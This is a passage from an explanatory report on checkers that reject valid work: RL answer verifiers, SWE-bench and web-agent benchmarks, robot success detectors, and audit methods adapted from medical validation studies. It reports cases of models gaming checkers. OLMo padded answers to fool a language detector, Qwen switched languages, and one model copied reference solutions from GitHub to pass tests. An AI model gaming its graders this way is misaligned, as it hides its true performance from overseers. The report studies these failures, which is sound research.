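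The format errors changed Qwen's style but did almost no other harm. OLMo also lost very little when it dropped the markup, but it ended nine points lower when the checker required it. Inconsistency doesn't fully explain this loss, because even with sixteen attempts at each question, OLMo found the right answer to 90% of them, compared with 96% after training with a perfect checker. Requiring one format may have done more harm than forbidding one because it ruled out every alternative.

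Egashira and colleagues say that random errors and systematic false negatives both delay learning, but that the model ends up about as accurate as it would have with a perfect checker. That fits the results for Qwen, but OLMo lost nine points in one case and more than thirteen in another. Longer training might have closed these gaps, though nobody knows how much longer.

The checker that rejected English relied on a language-detection program, and at first it rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Egashira and colleagues again describe the result as a delay, longer than the one from the format errors, so the switch doesn't seem to have reduced final accuracy much. But the replies became less useful because someone who asked a question in English might not be able to read them, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this.

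OLMo got around the same checker differently. It kept writing in English but added repetitive words that caused the language detector to make mistakes. OLMo was like the patients who took a pill from their own box and then opened the monitored bottle to trigger the cap. It exploited a flaw in the detector, but it still had to solve the problem to get the reward. The padding made its responses longer and harder to read without making them more correct.

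A workaround that is harmless with one checker can be dangerous with another. When Egashira and colleagues added a second flaw, the new checker still rejected English, but it also accepted any response that contained "Certainly" and passed as non-English. Qwen's training was only delayed, because its Chinese answers didn't include the word. OLMo's accuracy collapsed completely, a worse result than with the "Certainly" flaw alone.

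Models also learn to get past real checkers. Gupta and Joshi credit Chen and colleagues with observing that policies learned to append a box to pass Math-Verify. The change adds only a few characters if the box holds the answer the model had already reached, and if the prompt had asked for a box, the model has simply started to follow instructions.

Requiring boxed answers can still distort measurements of a model's progress. Gupta and Joshi report that the way a checker extracts answers can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. When a model's score rises early in training, part of the improvement may come from the model learning to box answers it was already getting right.

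Learning the accepted format may also explain why better checkers sometimes help little. Chen and colleagues trained xVerify, a family of language models that check answers, and it was far more accurate than Math-Verify on a fixed set of responses. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. If a policy quickly learns to write answers that Math-Verify can parse, Math-Verify will wrongly reject few answers, and a better checker will have little to correct. Learning an accepted format would be harder in general science, where no single format suits every answer.

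### Are false negatives the safer error?

Researchers disagree about how much it matters when a checker rejects correct answers. Some consider these false negatives the safer kind of error because they mostly slow training, while false positives can ruin it. Others point to runs that ended with lower accuracy, and to questions a model can't learn from at all because the checker rejects every correct answer.

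The best evidence that false negatives are safer comes from systematic errors. A policy can benefit from a systematic false positive without solving anything, but to get around a systematic false negative, it still has to produce a correct answer. In the "python" runs, the models learned to write something that looked like code and then made up its output. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, even the worst format error left OLMo at 84.6%, while the milder of the two word triggers left it at 54.3%.

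The evidence on random errors is weaker. Rad and colleagues trained a model to write Python using each of two faulty checkers, both with a J of 0.3. The first rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones, while the second accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones. Accuracy rose from 12.8% to 16.0% with the first, 14.6% with the second, and 20.8% with a perfect checker. Accepting wrong programs therefore did slightly more damage than rejecting correct ones.

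But Rad and colleagues' own theory implies that the order should depend on how good the model already is. In GRPO, the average advantage of a correct answer over a wrong one is J divided by the standard deviation of the recorded rewards. The table applies this formula to the same two checkers.

| Model's true success rate | Gap with a perfect checker | Gap when 70% of correct answers fail | Gap when 70% of wrong answers pass |
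|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.76 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 3.33 | 0.68 | 1.76 |

When the model succeeds 10% of the time, the first checker, which makes only false negatives, rewards just 3% of attempts, all of them correct, so each reward is a strong signal. The second checker, which makes only false positives, rewards 73% of attempts, most of them wrong. When the model succeeds 90% of the time, the second checker rejects only 3% of attempts, all of them wrong, while the first rejects 73%, most of them correct. By this formula, false negatives are the milder error for a model that usually fails, and false positives for one that usually succeeds.

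The Python model never solved more than about a fifth of the problems, so it stayed in the range where false negatives should do less harm. OLMo became much more accurate on its sums, and random false negatives did more damage there, leaving it at 80.0% instead of 87.4%. Qwen doesn't fit the pattern, since it did about two points better with random false negatives. The formula also assumes large groups of answers and GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so its gap would be 0.3 throughout the last two columns.

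Rad and colleagues also calculated how quickly the last mistakes disappear. If the checker is perfect or makes only false positives, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If it makes any false negatives, the share shrinks in proportion to 1/t, which is much slower. They cite this result in support of their finding that false negatives are more tolerable, but for a model that is already good, it is evidence that false positives are more tolerable.

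### When a delay becomes a loss

Part of the disagreement is about when training ends. Rad and colleagues' claim that random errors change only the speed of learning applies to training that continues indefinitely, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Real runs stop when their budget runs out, and a model that learns half as fast will be less accurate at that point, even if it would have caught up eventually.

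With a drift penalty, training for longer may not help. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) proved in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that if the penalty's strength is fixed, random errors lower the accuracy at which training settles, because they weaken the reward but not the penalty that pulls the model back toward its starting point. The proof covers both false negatives and false positives, as long as J is above zero, and it agrees with Rad and colleagues' result for training with a penalty.

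El Mansouri and colleagues made a perfect checker randomly reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. The resulting losses ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model and the error rates. Gupta and Joshi suspect that the larger losses were partly due to the lack of clipping in most of the runs. Clipping is a common limit on how far one training step can change the policy. When El Mansouri and colleagues restored clipping in a short test, the result with noisy rewards improved by about six points.

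Systematic false negatives cause a lasting loss if the policy can't avoid them. The clearest case is a checker that rejects every answer in some domain, where Egashira and colleagues expect no improvement. Gupta and Joshi's survey lists this plateau as a finding, but Egashira and colleagues inferred it without running the experiment. Their reasoning is sound for group-relative training, though the model might still improve in the rejected domain by learning related skills elsewhere.

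Huang and colleagues' science results come closest to testing how these rejections affect training. Math-Verify rejected about half of the correct answers, and the model still improved by five points, compared with 8.6 when a backup checker recovered some of the rejected answers. A model can learn to box an answer or switch languages, but it can't always predict which of several equivalent expressions an answer key contains. Rejecting equivalent expressions is therefore probably more harmful than rejecting a format the model can learn to avoid, but less harmful than rejecting every answer in a domain.

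### Models that reject too much

A language model can reject correct answers more often than a rule-based checker does. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers on a mathematics benchmark and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

Some models reject far more correct answers. El Mansouri and colleagues tested AceMath-7B-RM, an Nvidia reward model that scores solutions without an answer key, on about 1,500 school mathematics problems. They turned its scores into passes and fails. Half the problems had correct answers, and the researchers had altered the numbers in the other half. The model rejected 39.2% of the correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of the wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.59. A second reward model, based on Llama 3.1, rejected 32.4%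 of the correct answers and accepted 21.6% of the wrong ones, for a J of 0.46.

Training with AceMath produced lower accuracy than training with the other reward model in all three comparisons. A small Llama model reached 52.5% with AceMath and 64.0% with the other reward model. A small Qwen model trained with Dr. GRPO reached 70.9% with AceMath and 72.6% with the other, and with GRPO it reached 72.4% and 76.5%. AceMath should have produced the higher accuracy if false negatives were always the safer error, or if J alone determined the result.

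These results don't cleanly separate the effects of the two kinds of error. The measured rates come from answers with altered numbers, and AceMath may have accepted a larger share of the policies' actual mistakes. It may also have rejected some styles of solution more often than others, which an average rate doesn't show. Still, the results show that a low false-positive rate on a test set doesn't guarantee good training.

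Wrongful rejections can also be concentrated on hard problems, which an average rate does not show. Gupta and Joshi describe another checker that works without an answer key. It rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of correct responses to the hardest quarter. A model trained with such a checker would get no reward for about half of its correct responses to the hardest problems, the ones it most needed to practice.

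## Code tests, agent benchmarks and robot sensors that reject valid solutions

Unlike a mathematics checker, which has to recognize one final answer, a program that grades a software fix, a purchase on a website or a robot's grasp has to judge effects or steps. People who build these programs tend to start from one known solution and can accidentally turn its details into requirements.

### How a working patch fails

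SWE-bench is a set of coding tasks drawn from real issue reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch must pass every test in two groups, which the model never sees. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix, the reference patch, is applied. Tests in the second group pass both before and after the fix, and check that existing features still work.

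The developers wrote the new tests to check their own fix, so a test can depend on decisions that the issue report never mentions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of a user who wanted a diagram-drawing tool to read Python's type hints. The developers put part of their solution in a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. If a patch reads the hints correctly but has no function with that name, the test file crashes on import before checking any diagram.

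Other tests require an exact message. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the bug report describes a function that ignores one of its settings. The test requires a warning that the setting is being phased out, in wording the developers chose while discussing their fix, so a model that makes the setting work would fail.

A test suite can also check more than the task describes. The developers of the algebra library SymPy fixed three problems with a function in a single patch. The SWE-bench task based on that patch describes only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the problem described and failed the tests for the other two.

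Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study of 177 patches judged correct. A quarter of them used different code from the developers' versions, and some changed a different part of the program.

### What the audits found

In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. By that rule, 61.1% of the tasks had tests that might reject valid solutions, and 38.3% had unclear descriptions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these or other serious problems. These percentages are high estimates because a single reviewer could flag a task, and OpenAI acknowledged that the filter was probably too strict.

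OpenAI built a 500-task benchmark called SWE-bench Verified from the remaining tasks. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the old one. Part of the rise came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the removed tasks had been impossible.

The 2026 audit looked for flaws that the first review had missed. OpenAI's o3 model attempted the tasks 64 times, and OpenAI selected the 138 that it didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

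- 49 had tests that enforced particular implementation details.
- 26 had tests for features that the description didn't mention.
- 7 had other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because a model kept failing them. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be flawed. That may be why Epoch AI, a research group that had reviewed the benchmark earlier, considered its error rate relatively low. But a modest error rate matters more as models improve. If all 82 flawed tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, and the best score at the time of the audit was already 80.9%.

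Some models met the hidden requirements by remembering them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's later history. Tests like this reward a model for having seen the answer in training and fail an equally capable model that hasn't.

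OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate panel of engineers judged 249 broken. In one task, the instructions showed a line of text beginning with a single space, but the hidden tests required two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

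Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks, so if 30% were broken, the models must have passed at least a third of those. Some broken tasks had tests that were too weak, and some models found the answer elsewhere. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that one leading model copied reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

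Dan and colleagues reviewed all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480. The table counts each task once, under its main problem.

| Problem | Tasks | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | 247 | Correct patches fail |
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 141 | Correct patches fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Correct patches fail |
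| Tests miss part of the work | 34 | Wrong patches pass |
| Instructions give away the solution | 22 | The task is too easy |
| Other | 21 | Varies |

Many of the changes to grading programs only limited which tests would run. A task could receive such a change without ever having rejected a correct patch, so the top three rows don't show that 403 tasks had rejected correct patches.

Some grading faults were unrelated to the patch's design. In one task, every correct patch had to update a sample settings file. The hidden tests included their own changes to that file, and the grader couldn't apply them on top of the model's version. As with the silent pill bottle, it recorded the missing measurement as a failure. Such conflicts caused 44 failed runs across two models.

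Other repairs changed only a few words of the instructions. One task asked for a list of the applications installed on a Mac, and the instructions implied that an unreadable entry should appear as "Sample.app". The test required "Sample". Once the instructions said to drop ".app", all five systems tested solved the task, which none had solved before. In a set of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no tested system had solved in the old version. All the leading systems now solve 15.

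### When models write the tests

Developers increasingly ask language models to write extra tests, often to catch wrong patches that pass the original tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked such tests by running them on the reference patch, which they should accept. Of 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the patch, a defect rate of 61.9%. Rajan examined six faulty tests and found a plain mistake in each, such as importing from the wrong place or expecting the opposite of the documented behavior.

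The rate comes from tests that Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, wrote for only 11 tasks. The system also asked for a new test after each failure, so difficult cases may be overrepresented. Even so, the size of the problem is hard to dismiss, because a test that imports from the wrong place will reject every patch, even a correct one.

Running each new test on the reference patch catches these mistakes easily, but it can't show whether the test would reject a different correct patch. Wu and colleagues describe the SWE-ABS project, which used the reference patches to write stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. When its developers inspected all 500 tasks, they found 53 with new tests tied to particular behavior of the reference patch. They revised or removed those tests before using the suite.

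Another benchmark, SWEPatchTest, evaluates model-written tests on large pools of patches. The best system wrote tests that failed on the old code and passed on the reference patch for 59% of tasks. Its tests also accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one for only 9% of tasks. Patches were labeled correct or wrong by each benchmark's official tests, so some labels may be mistaken. Still, Wu and colleagues conclude that a test's success on the reference patch is weak evidence of how it will treat other patches.

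Filtering patches with such tests can discard many correct ones. In an experiment with SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce reported bugs, the filter rejected four out of five correct patches. Fewer than half of the patches that passed were correct by the official tests.

### Do strict tests keep out bad work?

Tests that reject good patches often fail to stop bad ones, because a test that requires a particular function name does not check the cases its writer overlooked. Losing some good patches would be reasonable if the same tests also caught the bad ones, since merging a faulty patch may harm a project more than rejecting a good one.

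Wu and colleagues report an audit of 877 patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. When the auditors ran all of the developers' tests instead of the benchmark's selection, 68 patches failed. The auditors also generated new inputs and found 260 patches that behaved differently from the reference. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. The total number of wrong patches is therefore unclear, but it is well above zero. The benchmark's tests also reject good patches.

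SWE-Bench Pro has similar gaps. Dan and colleagues found a task where a cache could pass without storing any data. Rajan found incorrect patches that pass in both SWE-bench Verified and the repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro.

Stricter tests can help if they check more of the behavior that the task asks for. After its developers removed the unfair tests, the SWE-ABS suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. Some of these may have been valid, because added tests can reject valid patches as well as incorrect ones. In an older study, generated tests flagged 16 of 257 patches that people had labeled correct. Closer inspection showed that ten of the 16 were incorrect and six were valid.

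A specific function name, like a required file format, can be a legitimate part of the task, but then the instructions should state it. Dan and colleagues followed this rule in their repairs. The instructions had to mention any behavior that a hidden test checked, though not how the reference patch achieved it. They discarded tasks whose tests only checked how the reference patch was written, since stating that would have given away the solution.

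Rejecting good work may also encourage cheating, since Gupta and Joshi report that illegitimate shortcuts take hold more readily when legitimate reward is scarce.

### Checking the steps or the result

Web agents are language models that operate a browser. A checker can compare an agent's actions with a reference sequence or examine only the result.

Suppose a user asks an agent to add the cheapest kettle in a shop to the cart. The reference sequence is to open the kettle category and sort by price, but the agent finds the same kettle through the search box and adds it. A checker that compares steps would fail the agent, while one that checks the cart's contents would pass any route to the right kettle.

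Checking the result removes many blind spots, but not all of them. WebArena, a widely used benchmark, tests agents on its own copies of a shop, a forum and other sites. *WebChoreArena* (2025), which uses the same method, describes three kinds of check: the text of the agent's answer, the address of the final page, and selected parts of a page after the agent has finished. An agent could fail the address check if it finds the right information but stops on a different page, or fail the page check if it picks a different but equally suitable listing.

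*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) offers a checklist for this problem. One item requires the reference to include every state that could result from completing the task successfully. This is easy when the task is to find the cheapest kettle and only one qualifies, but much harder for a request such as "find me a good used phone and make an offer".

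Sometimes the steps do matter. An agent that puts the right kettle in the cart after ordering three wrong ones has caused harm, and a check of the cart alone would miss it. Developers following the checklist therefore also check parts of the site that the task shouldn't have changed, which catches the unwanted orders without forcing every agent to follow the same path.

### Rule-based scores and expert reviewers

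In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured how often such rules are wrong. They collected 1,302 runs by four models on five web benchmarks, and six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning to decide whether each run succeeded. On a sample of runs that two experts each reviewed, the experts agreed 89.3% of the time.

The benchmarks' rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful, and about one in six of the runs they accepted were failures according to the experts. One question was which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent answered with a full sentence naming Acadia National Park, and the checker rejected the answer because it allowed only the name.

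The table gives success rates on three of the benchmarks. VisualWebArena has tasks that involve images, and WorkArena++ has office tasks on a business platform.

| Model | WebArena: experts | WebArena: rules | VisualWebArena: experts | VisualWebArena: rules | WorkArena++: experts | WorkArena++: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 28.3% | 23.9% | 18.4% | 8.1% |
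| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 35.9% | 17.4% | 18.4% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 21.7% | 17.4% | 13.8% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | not tested | not tested | 9.2% | 3.5% |

The rules scored every model too low, but by very different amounts. On WebArena, they scored Claude 24 points too low and Qwen 4 points too low. *An Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports an average gap of 9.8 points between the rules and human reviewers on the same collection of runs.

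These models are now old, and newer ones may be better at giving answers in the expected form. Some rejections may also have been fair, if the task asked for a particular format.

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in how they measured success. Many of these flaws inflated scores. In τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a nonrefundable ticket. An agent that never replied passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. The scoring rule made the opposite mistake from the pill-bottle program by counting silence as a correct refusal.

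They also found that flaws in WebArena's text matching raised scores by 5.2%, which seems to contradict the results from *AgentRewardBench*. But WebArena matches text in more than one way. *Surfer 2* (2025), a report on a web agent, counts 45 tasks that require an exact match and 176 that require only that the answer contain certain words. An exact match can reject a correct sentence, while a word search can accept a wrong answer that includes the right words. Whether the total score is too high or too low depends on the agents and the tasks sampled.

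Similar problems have persisted. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) reports that a human review of all 165 tasks in a shorter version of WebArena found a consistent gap between recorded and observed performance. The causes it lists include exact text matching, answer formats, checks that cover only part of the final state, and differences in when agents stop. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes WebArena-Verified, a corrected version of the full benchmark, as having audited tasks and reference answers. Scores from the original and corrected versions aren't directly comparable.

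### When the better model ranks lower

A checker that rejects valid solutions can change how models rank, because models solve tasks in different ways and the checker may miss a larger share of one model's successes than another's. If it missed the same share for every model, all the scores would be too low but the ranking would stay the same.

Suppose two models attempt the same 100 tasks, and the checker never accepts a wrong solution.

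| | Tasks solved | Solved by routes the checker rejects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| Model Y | 60 | 5 | 55 |

X solves 80 tasks and Y solves 60, but X finishes 5 points behind because the checker's sensitivity is 62.5% for X and 92% for Y. The order reverses whenever the sensitivity for X is less than three quarters (60/80) of that for Y. Adding more tasks of the same kind would only make researchers more confident in the wrong order.

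This happened in the *AgentRewardBench* results. The experts rated GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL on all three benchmarks in the earlier table. Under the rules, Qwen led on WebArena and WorkArena++ and tied GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, where GPT-4o was 14 points ahead in the experts' ratings. The samples were small, and Qwen's lead on WebArena appears to come from about three tasks. But a company choosing between the two models on the official scores would probably have picked the weaker one.

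Flawed tests can also cause evaluators to miss a dangerous ability. OpenAI used SWE-bench partly to track how well its models could act on their own, under its framework for managing serious risks. In 2024, it warned that flawed tests could lead it to underestimate models in the areas where it most needed accurate results.

### What a robot's sensors miss

A program that tests code can read the output exactly, but a robot's checker usually has to infer what happened from cameras and other sensors. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) survey about 150 checkers for robot policies and name these imperfect observations as one reason it is hard to tell whether a robot has succeeded.

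In a simulation, a program can read the position of every object and test whether a cup is on a shelf. On a real robot, it has to estimate those positions, so the test is only as accurate as the estimates. Developers can instead train a model to judge success from video, but it may misjudge situations unlike those in its training data. A camera also can't show a cup hidden behind the robot's arm.

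Some rules cover the robot's whole movement. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that the gripper must close within 0.25 meters of the table. The checker gives a positive score if the gripper closes at 0.1 meters and a negative one at 0.3. A robot that picks up a tall bottle by its neck, 0.3 meters above the table, would fail even if its grip was perfect. That failure is fair if the rule is meant to limit damage from drops, but if whoever wrote the rule was just picturing a short cup, it wrongly rejects a valid grip.

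Developers use the same kinds of checker at several stages of a robot's development, so one error can spread. Suppose a robot can place a cup on a shelf from the front or from the side. When it works from the side, its arm blocks the camera, and the success detector records a failure. The error could then have several effects:

- Developers who filter human demonstrations with the detector would discard the side placements before training begins.
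- In reinforcement learning, a side placement would earn no reward, even if the cup landed safely.
- When the robot considers several possible actions, a checker with the same bias would rank the side approach lower.
- A monitor that watches the robot at work might stop a good side placement or call for human help.
- In the final evaluation, a policy that often worked from the side would score worse than one that never did.

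If developers used the same detector throughout, the trained robot would nearly always work from the front. Its recorded success rate would look high, as in the two-route example, and the problem would show up only when something blocked the front of a shelf.

Stopping a robot partway also prevents anyone from showing that the checker was wrong. Someone can test a rejected patch again later, but nobody can know whether an interrupted placement would have worked. Wan and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, a system that hands control to a person when the robot's situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure. A sound but unusual approach may well register as unfamiliar. In systems of this type, the person's corrections often become training data, so an unnecessary takeover could teach the robot to avoid an action that would have succeeded.

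Human reviewers come closest to judging the intended task, but their time is expensive. In their survey, Wan and colleagues find that high scores are less informative about the task the cheaper, faster and more frequent a checker's verdicts are. Many of the cheaper checkers are trained on human labels, so they can miss the same things the reviewers miss. A reviewer who watches the same blocked camera view may also record the side placement as a failure.

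Developers can save robot time by testing policies in model-generated video. This works only if each generated run ends in the same success or failure as the real run would have. If the video model's training data contains few examples of a cup being placed from the side, the model might show the cup falling, and even a perfect detector would then record a failure that would not have happened in the real run.

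## How to find out what a sensor misses

Developers can't find what a sensor misses from its records alone, because a missed success and a real failure leave the same entry. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers also generally can't detect the opposite error, in which a checker accepts wrong answers, from what they observe during training. In both cases, someone has to check separately whether the work was right.

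Medical researchers do this in validation studies. Developers can use the same procedure for a checker:

1. **List the valid routes.** Designers will think of some, and others turn up in user complaints, rejected work and the outputs of other models.
2. **Choose a reference standard that fails for different reasons than the sensor.** A urine test works whichever container the pill came from. A second program that uses the checker's own parser will probably fail on the same answers.
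3. **Grade random samples of both accepted and rejected work.** The graders shouldn't see the sensor's verdicts.
4. **Calculate error rates for each route and group.**
5. **Repeat the audit** when the policy, the tasks or the sensor changes.

Complaints help with the first step but can't replace the third, because people who complain aren't a random sample and there are no complaints from a language model in training.

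### A worked audit

Suppose a checker has accepted 400 of a model's outputs and rejected 600. Experts grade 100 random outputs from each pile and find that 98 of the acceptances and 20 of the rejections are correct. Each graded acceptance represents four outputs and each graded rejection represents six, which gives these estimates:

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
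| Correct | 392 | 120 | 512 |
| Wrong | 8 | 480 | 488 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

The wrong-rejection share is 20%, but the miss rate is about 23% (120 of 512). Specificity is 98% and Youden's J is 0.75. The model's recorded success rate is 40%, while its true rate is about 51%.

These figures come from small samples. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a range of 13% to 29% for the true share when 20 out of 100 graded rejections are correct. The 600 rejections could therefore include 80 to 173 correct outputs, and the miss rate could be about 17% to 31%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the rejections, so grading four times as many of them would roughly halve the range, while grading more acceptances would barely change it.

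Grading more accepted outputs would help estimate the other error, though, which is accepting wrong outputs. If 2 of the 100 graded outputs are wrong, there could be as few as 2 or as many as 28 wrong outputs among all 400 accepted.

The average can also hide a blind spot. Suppose the graders note whether each correct output ends in a bare number or a full sentence, and find that 4 of the 98 ending in a number were rejected, compared with 16 of the 20 ending in a sentence.

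| Form of the answer | Correct and accepted | Correct and rejected | Miss rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 376 | 24 | 6% | 2–14% |
| Sentence | 16 | 96 | 86% | 67–95% |

The sentence estimate uses only 20 graded outputs, but the intervals are far apart. If a route is too rare for even a rough estimate, graders can sample more of it and give each of those outputs less weight in the overall average.

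### What one-sided checking hides

If the experts had graded only acceptances, they would have learned that 98% of them were correct, but they would have learned nothing about the rejections. The miss rate could have been as low as zero, or as high as 60% if every rejected output was correct.

A trial of HIV-prevention pills is an example of one-sided checking. Agot, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of Self-Report and Pill-Count Measures of Adherence*, tested stored blood from 150 randomly chosen participants. At 1,105 visits, women had reported taking pills on at least six of the previous seven days, but drug levels supported only 38% of these reports. Pill counts did worse, at 26%. This check was right for a trial with too many favorable reports, but it can't show how often the measures missed women who were taking the pills, because the researchers didn't publish the matching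 figures for unfavorable reports.

Grading a larger share of acceptances than of rejections can also mislead. Suppose the experts grade all 400 acceptances but only 60 random rejections, of which 12 are correct. If they calculate rates from the graded cases alone, the miss rate appears to be 12 out of 404, or 3%, and specificity appears to be 86%. The true figures are 23% and 98%. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of medical research, describes this problem as partial verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive test are more likely to get the reference test, and it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

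The remedy in this example is to count each graded rejection ten times, because the experts graded one in ten. That works only if they chose the 60 at random. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) identifies 48 statistical methods for handling cases that never got the reference test. These methods need some assumption about why the cases went unchecked, but an auditor who samples at random already knows the reason.

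Comparing the checker with a language model and asking a person to settle only the disagreements can save money, but the resulting estimates are biased. Medical researchers call this method discrepancy analysis, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that it is generally not recommended for that reason. In the worked audit, suppose the language model wrongly rejects 60 of the 120 correct outputs that the checker rejected, and judges everything else correctly. No person would see those 60, so the miss rate would appear to be 60 out of 452, or 13%. Some modified versions also send the person a sample of the agreements, but it isn't yet clear that this removes enough of the bias.

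### When the reference standard is wrong too

Expert graders make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when nearly all the answers they review are wrong. Suppose the graders in the worked audit approve 5% of wrong answers but never reject a correct one. Some of the 20 rejected answers they marked correct would then be wrong. The true share of correct answers among the rejections would be (0.20 − 0.05) / 0.95, or about 16%, and the miss rate would drop from 23% to just under 20%. This correction is simple, but it requires the graders' error rates, which are often unknown.

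Sometimes the reference standard measures something slightly different from the behavior. The urine test that Thomas and colleagues used to check India's phone system stays positive for about two days after a dose, so a patient who took the drug every other day could pass on any day. The researchers acknowledge that they probably overestimated daily adherence.

Thomas and colleagues excluded about 8% of the results because the patients' only recent calls fell in the test's "gray zone", when a dose may or may not show up. That is reasonable, but an audit should report how much the excluded cases could change the result. The phone system's published sensitivity is 70%. If all of the roughly 50 excluded patients had been taking the drug, it could have been anywhere from 64% to 73%, depending on whether their calls counted.

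Plausible reference standards can also disagree. *Accuracy and concordance of measurement methods to assess non-adherence after renal transplantation* describes a study of 78 kidney-transplant patients at a German hospital. At the start, doctors rated 6.4% of them as nonadherent, 28.6% reported lapses, and 15.4% had blood levels of their main drug that varied enough to suggest nonadherence. The three measures showed no significant agreement. Of the 22 patients who reported lapses, doctors had rated three as nonadherent, and four had suspect blood levels.

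The result of testing a sensor against just one of these measures would depend heavily on which one was chosen. The researchers also combined the measures, counting a patient as nonadherent if any of the three indicated it, which raised the figure to 40.8%. A combined standard like this catches more real lapses but also includes the false alarms of every measure. Blood levels, for example, can vary because of food, metabolism or other drugs. If a patient took every dose but was wrongly counted as nonadherent, a sensor that failed to detect those doses would appear to be right.

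For the next three months, the patients used an electronic pillbox and answered questions by phone every two weeks. The two records agreed moderately to strongly, and the researchers concluded that they were equally accurate. But the researchers had corrected the pillbox data using the patients' own diaries, so they were partly comparing patients' reports with other reports from the same patients. Even after the corrections, the pillbox recorded an average of 0.83 missed doses per patient, while patients reported 0.26. We can't tell from the study which figure was closer to the truth.

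### Estimating accuracy without a trusted standard

Two imperfect checks can sometimes reveal each other's errors. Suppose a checker and a separate judge never accept a wrong answer, and their misses are unrelated. If the judge accepts 500 outputs, all 500 are correct. If the checker accepts 400 of those, we can estimate its sensitivity at about 80% without any human grading.

The statisticians Hui and Walter developed a method for tests that also make false positives. It is a latent-class model, which means that it treats the truth about each case as a hidden category. It needs results from two tests in two populations. In each population, the share of cases that both tests accept is

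Se₁ × Se₂ × p + (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × (1 − p)

Se and Sp are the tests' sensitivities and specificities, and p is the share of cases that are truly valid. Similar formulas give the shares of cases that only one test accepts or that both reject. The four shares add up to one, so each population provides three independent numbers. Two populations provide six, just enough to solve for the six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two values of p.

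*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations*, which applies the model to blood tests, lists three assumptions:

- The share of valid cases differs between the populations.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in every population.
- The tests' errors are independent once the truth about a case is known.

The third assumption is the most dangerous one when looking for blind spots. Suppose two checkers are perfect except that both reject every answer written as a sentence, and a fifth of correct answers take that form. The checkers will agree on every output, and the model will estimate that both have a sensitivity of 100%, when the true figure is 80%. If 80% of the outputs in one population are correct, the model will estimate 64%, because it counts the correct answers written as sentences as wrong.

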